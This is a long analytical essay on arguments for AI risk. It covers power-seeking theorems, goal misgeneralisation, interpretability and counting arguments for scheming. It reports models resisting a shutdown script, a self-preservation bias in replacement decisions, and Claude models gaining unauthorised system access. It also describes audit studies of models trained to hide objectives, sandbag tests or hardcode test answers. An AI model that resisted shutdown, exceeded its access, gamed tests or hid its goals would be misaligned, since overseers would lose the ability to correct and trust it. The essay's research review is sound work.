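In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow approaches the question through decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He models our ignorance by picking her desires at random, so that no outcome is more likely to please her than any other, and learning how much she likes one outcome gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

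Gallow first shows that if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would bring her resources. Resources might be useful, but getting them has drawbacks, and we don't know how much she would mind those. For example, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop new technology would only delay the milk.

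Rationality does make some choices more likely than others when Sia has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row. Gallow finds three biases:

- towards actions that leave less to chance
- towards keeping her present desires
- towards actions that give her more choices later

These biases can be small. Gallow illustrates the first with three actions that leave different amounts to chance, and Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources.

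The door example shows how this fits with Turner's theorem. If there were only one place behind the door, shutting down would be best in half the orders. Going through the door is best in two-thirds of them only because it leads to a further choice, which is Gallow's third bias. Survival often leaves an agent with more choices, so this bias can favor survival. But Gallow points out that a highly disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down, and then his first bias would count against survival.

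One of the biases Gallow describes is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals.

A natural objection to Gallow's method is that an agent would probably value similar outcomes similarly, so its desires wouldn't be independent. Gallow has replied that anyone who dislikes his way of spreading the probabilities should say which alternative makes power-seeking likely. That is a fair challenge to people who think the argument works without knowledge of how AI systems get their goals. People who study training could try to answer it with evidence about the goals training tends to produce.

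### How much of the argument survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks the critics have missed something true. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results, including results that depend partly on luck. An agent with more power can do everything it could have done with less, and possibly something better. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose greater power. If the extra power improves its prospects whatever its goals, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get it.

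Tarsney thinks this partly supports the claim about survival, because an agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that we can't always say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with the other three equally likely. The table shows the agent's best chance of getting an outcome it likes.

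| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please would rather make its favourite outcome more likely. So we can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

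The prediction is much stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve almost any goal. It is weaker if AI systems operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and trying to gain power is risky. Whether any AI will get such a chance depends on technology, rival systems and governments. A proof can't settle that question, and experience training models would help answer only part of it.

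An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney doesn't defend the whole case for AI risk, and is unsure how much weight to give it. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". So even if the critics are right that the theorems don't establish that power-seeking is likely, it could still be likely enough to justify the AI experts' 3%.

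Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends instrumental convergence against Gallow without using random goals. Most goals take time to achieve, so an agent that is sure of its goal would, other things being equal, gain from making people less likely to switch it off or change the goal. Clark thinks this applies even to an agent that wants people to flourish. It couldn't achieve its goal by killing them, but it might gain by making sure that nobody ever used the off switch.

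Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The argument also doesn't cover agents that are unsure of their goals, which might welcome correction. It therefore supports Thorstad's claim that power would be useful but doesn't establish how far an agent would go to get it.

### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers can also test whether existing systems resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

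The researchers had also told the models to finish the problems, which could explain the resistance without a drive to survive. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, though only to 72% in Grok 4. An instruction to put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, although a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted.

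A general reader could have noticed that the original instructions conflicted, but finding out how much the conflict mattered took researchers with access to the models.

Models may still favour themselves in less obvious ways. In tests for *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models decided whether a better-performing candidate should replace the system in use. Models playing the system in use tended to keep themselves if the candidate was only slightly better, but when they played the candidate, most favoured the switch even if its advantage was small. Ordinary caution about replacing a working system would apply in both roles, so it can't easily explain the difference. But the bias faded as the candidate's advantage grew, and favouring oneself over a slightly better candidate is much less extreme than seizing power regardless of the consequences.

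Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proved a theorem about shutdown that applies to a single agent and doesn't count possible goals. If an agent expects to do better by staying on, and has no preference about tampering with the off switch in itself, it will reliably stop people from pressing the switch. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. An agent may similarly prefer to stay on and still shut down on request, either because it respects people's wishes or because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong.

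This shows that a preference for staying on needn't lead to resistance, but a dog learns to obey an owner who can easily overpower it. It will take experiments as well as philosophy to find out whether developers can train the same habit into a system they can't overpower. Thornley himself has helped train agents that have no preference about how long they keep running.

### Were the critics generalists?

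Following Turner's proofs takes some university mathematics. Thorstad left one result out of his explanation because it would have made his paper much more demanding. But a careful reader who has been told what "most" means can understand the Dreamland and old lady examples without any mathematics.

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney are philosophers who didn't need to train a model to find these gaps, but they had studied the arguments closely. Gallow wrote his draft during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. Southan, Ward and Semler developed their paper in a reading group led by the philosopher Adam Bales, who co-wrote the survey of arguments for AI risk. Thorstad examined several theorems in detail in an earlier version of his critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow and Tarsney both thank Thornley, Simon Goldstein and Nathaniel Sharadin for comments. Sharadin's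 own criticism, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

These critics had become specialists in the argument, though not in machine learning. They had probably gained some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, through months or years of discussion with people who work on AI risk. Several of them came away thinking the argument was weaker than its supporters claim, so joining those discussions doesn't always persuade people.

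A generalist might still have reached much the same verdict with less effort. Garfinkel described the problem with counting possibilities in 2020, and Turner and colleagues listed the main limits of their theorems themselves. But someone who read only their abstract could easily take their result that "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power" as a prediction about real AI.

Technical knowledge led critics to a different weakness. Thorstad and Gallow mostly accepted the model of AI as an agent that maximises its goals, and asked what follows from it. The researcher who changed Turner's mind knew how neural networks learn, and doubted that the model describes them. Thorstad mentions such doubts but sets them aside.

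## Opacity of learned goals: what interpretability can and cannot read

Even if a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal and a reason to seek power, its developers could avoid disaster by finding out what it wanted before they released it. The opacity argument is that they may be unable to. It goes like this:

1. Training adjusts a system according to what it does, so it selects for behaviour.
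2. Several different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Nobody can read off which of those goals a system has.
4. A dangerous goal may therefore go unnoticed until circumstances change and the goal calls for different behaviour.

A general reader can safely accept that training selects for behaviour, because this is little more than a description of how training works. But it is an empirical question whether trained systems pick up unintended goals that fit their training, and so is how much researchers can see inside them. The answers have changed a good deal since the XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022.

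### Keys, coins and shields

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When they then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

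Keys were scarce in the training mazes, so training could hardly have taught the agent the difference between valuing keys for their own sake and valuing only chests. With either goal, an agent will pick up nearly every key it can reach. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the same game to compare an agent rewarded only for chests with one rewarded for keys as well. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the best way to play is almost the same for both, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent rewarded for keys does best by making long detours to collect them.

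In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To test this, they made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest value to standing at the wall. So even for a very simple agent, identifying the goal took a purpose-built experiment, and the agent's movements and its reward estimates still suggested different goals.

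Putting the coin somewhere random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar remedy in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents could learn to seek shields for their own sake, though nobody rewarded them for getting one. Agents that trained on longer games, in which there were sometimes no monsters left, didn't make this mistake.

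These remedies work when developers know which situation to add. If they suspect that the coin might move, they can move it in training. But the situation that matters most to the case for AI risk is one where a system has a real chance to take and keep power. Developers can only simulate that in training, and the system might recognise the simulation.

### Traits that survive in language models

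Such a clean experiment is harder to run on a language model, because its training covers a huge range of situations and has no single intended goal like opening chests. The closest recent results concern traits more than goals. One example is emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad advice changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports another, from a study of Google's Gemini.

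Part of Gemini's training was to imitate answers written by another model, the teacher. A version of Gemini with only this kind of further training got confused about the date, expressed negative emotions, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly artificial test. Deleting the examples that showed an unwanted trait was surprisingly ineffective at removing it. For date confusion and blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the data transmit the traits to the model.

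This counts against the hope many readers would have that developers can tell what a model will learn by inspecting what they teach it. It isn't quite the keys-and-chests problem, though, because nobody has shown that Gemini learned a different goal that also fitted its training.

In a 2026 case that looks more like misgeneralisation, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A model with the goal of finishing tasks within limits and a model with the goal of just finishing them will behave alike until the limits get in the way, much as the two maze agents did until keys became plentiful. But this is Anthropic's own diagnosis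 of an accident, and nobody has tested it by training two models differently and comparing them.

Specialists are only beginning to measure how training shapes a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

### Reading neurons

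Developers can record every number inside a neural network while it runs. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean, which is harder. A natural place to start is the neuron, a small unit that responds strongly to some inputs and weakly or not at all to others. For years most researchers thought neurons were a poor guide, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts before studying them.

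In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the tangle was mostly an illusion. Cammarata estimated how many jobs each neuron has in Qwen3-32B, a publicly downloadable language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and on what one regards as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

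In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. This is a fairly easy test, since a passage about the *Titanic* is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about another shipwreck. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix meanings.

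Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

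*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from the sceptics, tests 23 models to see how many neurons each one needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count for each token (a word or part of one) rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure. But even if every neuron had a clear label, a person would still have to work out what 286,000 of them were doing together.

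### A concept, a plan and a goal

Nearly all of this progress is in reading concepts, whereas the opacity argument is about goals. Suppose researchers could see that the maze agent represented a key in the next corridor. It would need that concept whether its goal was keys or chests. Suppose they could also see that it planned to pick up the key and then go to the nearest chest. That plan also fits both goals. To know the goal, they would have to know what the agent would do in a maze with more keys than chests, which it might never have entered.

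Researchers can read single concepts in a model and also some steps of its reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the country on Spain's western border may represent Portugal internally without writing the word. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out such intermediate ideas, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds them more reliably. Reading a step towards an immediate answer is useful, but it falls far short of reading a plan that would take months, and even further short of reading the plan's purpose.

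It is often harder to read how the parts of a network work together than to read the parts themselves. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain one reason. Two readable components can have a strong connection that looks meaningful but has no use, perhaps because the two are never active together. Someone who read the connections like lines of a computer program would find functions that don't exist.

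Reading a model's goals is still an ambition. In July 2026, Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* listed questions that people overseeing a model would ideally like to ask, including whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, early 2025), written by about 30 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, surveyed the field's unsolved problems. Even Thorstad cites it when conceding that current systems remain difficult to interpret.

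Two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's followed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team changed direction because it needed to investigate recent misbehaviour and catch more of it. Complete understanding may still be possible, but it is unlikely to come soon from these teams.

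### Searching for something hidden

Developers may not need to read a model's goal directly if they can find it by investigation, as an accountant finds fraud without reading anyone's mind. Researchers test this by training a model to have a secret and asking others to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward system. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another exercise that year, teams had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and talking to the models wasn't enough.

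*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both exercises and replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the search many times. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 secrets, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of praising only researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its secret, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

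| Investigation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool (a helper model writes varied openings for the suspect model to continue) | 58.0% |
| Tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Hardest group of models, averaged across the tools | 22.2% |

The best tools relied on a model's outputs rather than its internals. For example, the investigator rarely discovered which models flattered Anthropic's researchers until it had a tool that made a model write the user's side of a conversation. The model then invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed whom it had been trained to flatter. Tools that examined a model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest models, but on average the investigator did slightly worse with them on models given the tougher training against confessing.

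An interpretability tool can identify a concept that a model represents without revealing the model's goal. When one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, such a tool showed that it was representing the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool, meant to make models honest, led some to confess to faults they didn't have.

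These rates may understate what developers can do. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may need less help to use the tools well. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, have since trained Haiku 4.5 to match a larger model at auditing, although in early attempts it learned to make up alarming findings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that studying neurons also helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

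But real audits may be harder. The investigator knew there was a secret. Narrow training of this kind leaves traces that may make the secret easier to find than one that arose gradually. Most of the secrets were habits, and only a few resembled goals, such as wanting users to become emotionally attached. None of the models was trying to work out what its investigator knew.

Suppose, generously, that an audit like this finds 58% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the odds that a model has a hidden goal fall to 42% of what they were, so a 10% probability falls to about 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22.2% of hidden goals, the probability falls to about 8%. An audit would have to find seven out of every eight hidden goals for a clean result to divide the odds by eight, which is the size of the gap between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters on extinction.

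### Would a generalist go wrong?

A generalist who had heard only that AI systems are "black boxes" would be wrong to think that researchers can't read any concepts inside them, but roughly right that nobody can read off a system's goal. The argument for AI risk depends on the point about goals, so knowing nothing about interpretability does surprisingly little harm to a person's judgment of that point.

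A little knowledge may be worse than none. Someone who read that 90% of neurons have one main job could easily conclude that researchers can now read a model's goals, and so underestimate the risk. They might also be reassured to hear that developers had removed a model's dangerous knowledge, although Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide such knowledge rather than remove it. Partial knowledge can lead people to overestimate the risk too. They might take the key-collecting agent as proof that training can't be trusted if they don't know that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced a similar fault in the coin game.

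A generalist would also have trouble keeping up. The opacity premise won't necessarily become less true as the science improves, because models are changing as well. Developers learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Researchers could be losing some of the information they got from written reasoning even as they get better at interpreting models' internals.

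Specialists don't have a great advantage in predicting what training will do. In late 2026, a research group trained models to have more or less of 24 traits, measured how each change affected the other traits, and invited people to predict the results. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports the scores on a scale where 0 means no information and 0.85 is the highest possible. Predictions based on human psychology scored 0.30. The best outside entry scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how one treats its blank answers. The organisers' own group had tested the psychological hypothesis, so the score for that hypothesis doesn't tell us how well a superforecaster would do. But if treating the models like people works about as well as anything else, technical knowledge hasn't yet improved predictions much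 here.

A careful reader can see without help that opacity doesn't make a dangerous goal likely, just as being unable to see into a locked room gives me no reason to think there is a tiger in it. The argument from opacity removes a source of reassurance. Estimating the probability of a dangerous goal takes other evidence, mainly knowledge of which goals training tends to produce.

### Trusting people without reading their brains

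We can't read other people's goals either, yet we let strangers drive buses and perform surgery. If years of good conduct are enough for a surgeon, it may seem unfair to ask for more from an AI system. Thorstad makes a related point about misgeneralisation. He expects the range of possible mistakes to narrow, "much as it does in humans", as systems become more capable and meet more varied situations in training.

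The usual reply is that we know a great deal about a surgeon before seeing any conduct. Surgeons are human, and we have long experience of what humans want, how they are brought up and how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Barnett and colleagues rely on that experience when they say that nobody should suspect a colleague's homemade cookies. We also limit our trust in people. A bank lets a new cashier handle a till, but it counts the money and wouldn't give the cashier sole control of every account. A surgeon with a terrible secret aim can harm only so many patients before somebody notices, whereas the case for AI risk is about systems that might not be stoppable by then.

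Developers can test a model in ways that a manager can't test an employee. They can copy it, put the copies through thousands of staged temptations, and change its internal activity to see what happens. But staged temptations are good evidence only if the model can't distinguish them from real ones, or would behave the same way if it could.

A generalist can follow this exchange and will probably think, correctly, that good behaviour is some evidence of good goals. The strength of that evidence depends on whether training on human writing makes a model enough like a person for our experience of people to apply. Engels and Nanda's results are a reason for caution. Gemini picked up a readiness to blackmail from its teacher through examples that nobody has been able to identify, which experience with people wouldn't have led anyone to expect.

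## Inductive bias: technical knowledge that cuts against the classic arguments

Developers who can't read a system's goal can still ask which goals their training is likely to produce. Many solutions usually fit the same training data, and any training method finds some of them more often than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Studying it has led some specialists to think that AI is less likely to turn against people than a well-known argument suggests, so technical knowledge can lower an estimate of the risk as well as raise it.

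### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether a model might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well. But a model that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible over the whole of the future might also collect coins, if it realises that doing well in training will protect its goal and give it a chance of power later. So might a model that wants staples, or happiness. The argument goes like this:

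1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to do well in training.
2. Schemers can do well with almost any long-term goal.
3. So more of the possible models that do well are schemers.
4. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers Mexican food. Training could similarly favour non-schemers as a class. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

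Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals, understands its own situation, and has learned long real-world tasks by the usual methods.

### The same argument about ordinary learning

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise, meaning they never do well on examples they haven't seen.

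Suppose a network receives three binary digits and answers yes or no. There are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A function assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 functions. Let the true rule be "yes if the first digit is 1". We train the network on five inputs until it correctly answers no to 000, 001 and 010, and yes to 100 and 101. It hasn't seen 011, 110 or 111. There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 ways to answer those three, so eight functions still fit the training data.

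| Function | 011 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if the first digit is 1 (the true rule) | no | yes | yes |
| Yes if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0 | no | no | no |
| Yes if the first digit is 1, or the other two both are | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes if the first digit is 1, except for 111 | no | yes | no |
| Yes if the first digit is 1, except for 110 | no | no | yes |
| Copy the third digit if the second is 1, otherwise copy the first | yes | no | yes |
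| Yes if the first digit is 1 or the other two both are, but not for 111 | yes | yes | no |
| Yes only for 011, 100 and 101 | yes | no | no |

If all eight were equally likely, the network would have a one in eight chance of getting all three new inputs right. When the true rule is simple, trained networks often do far better than this kind of count predicts.

For larger problems, a much smaller share of the functions that fit the examples also get unseen cases right. Belrose and Pope cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems. Among the functions that fit those examples, the share that also get most other sums right is so small that standard high-precision software couldn't calculate it. Yet networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

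Networks can learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. Those networks got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5%, even though the bad solutions were close by.

Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming deserves a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less, 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. To justify a number that low, they need evidence that training disfavours schemers, in addition to refuting an argument for scheming. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed subtle signs that it could escape. This is some evidence, but networks can learn such changes. For example,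 Dubiński and colleagues' models gave hardly any misaligned answers unless the prompt asked for a Python string.

### What "simple" means

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a bias in untrained networks. They gave a small network random parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

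The network took seven binary digits, so it had 128 possible inputs and could compute about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> functions. If these had all been equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and all of the most common ones were simple. The results fitted a limit on the probability of each function f:

P(f) ≤ 2<sup>b − aK(f)</sup>

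K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the limit. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote a function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and calculated how far it could be compressed. A string of alternating zeros and ones compresses far more than a random string, which hardly compresses at all. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

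In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias explains why networks generalise. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and picking one of them at random did no better than guessing. Trained networks did much better than guessing when the true rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. When the researchers weakened the bias by starting the networks with more widely spread parameters, the networks became significantly worse at learning simple rules. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the bias and saw the effect.

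The weakened networks were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times more likely to start with one of the simplest functions than with an average one. That preference wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity. So the number of possibilities matters, but we have to multiply it by how likely each one is. I doubt anyone could have guessed without measurements that a factor of 10<sup>25</sup> would be too small.

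These were small networks learning to classify inputs, and the bias may differ between designs. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with plainer networks. The basic task was to tell whether an odd number of digits in a hidden half of the input were 1. Transformers coped better with mislabelled examples but had trouble learning complex rules even with a lot of data. Paren attributes this to a stronger bias towards simplicity. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as plainer networks of the same relative width, and the training settings also differed, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

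Paren also notes that researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. Some definitions are based on how smoothly a function's output changes, some on how many parameters a network needs to learn it, and some on the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Philosophers have found a related gap in the explanation. Classical learning theory includes proofs that if a whole class of models is limited enough in what it can fit, good results in training will probably carry over to new data. In the newer explanations, training instead picks out a simple individual model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that whether an individual model is simple depends on the language we use to describe it, and they know of no comparable theorem linking that kind of simplicity to good generalisation. The explanation therefore rests on the assumption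 that real-world data is simple in the way networks favour. The experiments make this plausible for many ordinary tasks, but they don't show whether a schemer would count as simple.

### Counting networks instead of functions

Defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions, because training adjusts a network's parameters and many different settings can produce the same function. Suppose 65 of every 100 settings that fit our five training examples produce the true rule, and five produce each of the other seven functions (these numbers are invented). Counting functions gives the network a 12.5% chance of learning the rule, while counting settings gives it 65%.

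The safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied this way in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. His reply avoids the absurd conclusion that networks never generalise, because more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. But it doesn't establish whether most settings that do well in training produce schemers.

Steven Byrnes, another participant, thought that a bias towards simple specifications might favour a random goal. He compared the specification "the goal is helpfulness" with "the goal is" followed by whatever random contents are in the computer's memory. The second is shorter, and it would almost always produce a goal nobody intended.

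This example assumes that a model stores its goal in a separate place, which Belrose and Pope doubt. They think a system's goal is mostly a description of how it behaves, and that training a whole network for a task usually works better than building a general planner that could serve any goal. The example also draws on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction that gives shorter programs a higher probability. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured as a stand-in for the theory's preference for shorter programs. A specification that is short in English may not be easy for a network to learn.

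Researchers have begun to measure parameter settings directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a way to estimate how many settings near a trained network behave like it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines how much gradient descent, the usual training procedure, improves on choosing at random among the settings that fit the data. In simplified networks, gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as training data increased.

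If that holds for large models, counting settings could be a reasonable way to predict what training will produce. This would support the counting argument's method but not its conclusion. To apply the method to scheming, researchers would have to know which settings produce schemers. These studies may not show that, because they measure how networks behave, and a schemer may behave just like an honest model until it sees an opportunity to pursue its own goals.

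### A simple goal can be the wrong one

Suppose the developers of our three-digit network had wanted the rule in the table's second row, "yes if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0". The five training examples fit that rule too. A bias towards the simplest function, which helped before, would now probably lead the network to learn "yes if the first digit is 1" and wrongly answer yes to 110 and 111.

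Machine learning researchers call this kind of mistake a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, because they probably depend on superficial features of the training examples. For an AI assistant, "say what people approve of" might be a simpler goal than "tell the truth". A model with the simpler goal would be misaligned, though not necessarily a schemer.

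A bias toward simplicity might also favor schemers, since they can have any long-term goal, including very simple ones. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is probably small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up no more than a millionth of the model's capacity. And a schemer would have to understand honesty anyway to fake it.

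Scheming also requires extra reasoning. The model has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefits of a simpler goal.

Even a small disadvantage to scheming could matter a great deal. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If each step of training could halve the range of possible goals, overcoming those odds would take only 100 steps, and training a very large model may take more than a million. Knowing how long training lasts may therefore make the first number less alarming. But training can select against schemers only if they do worse at something, so a schemer that scored exactly as well as an honest model could survive every step.

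The comparison with ordinary learning is also weakest here. Developers find out that a network has merely memorised its training data by testing it on new examples. A schemer would do well on those tests because it would be trying to pass them. The long record of networks generalising successfully is therefore much better evidence against memorisation than against scheming.

### Learning from rewards

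Valle Pérez, Mingard and Paren studied networks that learn from labelled examples. Language models first learn to predict text in a similar way, but developers then train them further with rewards, which might favour different goals.

Belrose and Pope expect the difference to be modest. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so that rewards adjust what it learned from human writing rather than replace it. One participant in the discussion also pointed to Langosco and colleagues' coin game. A huge number of strange rules would have fitted the few levels where the coin had moved, but the agent learned to look for the coin.

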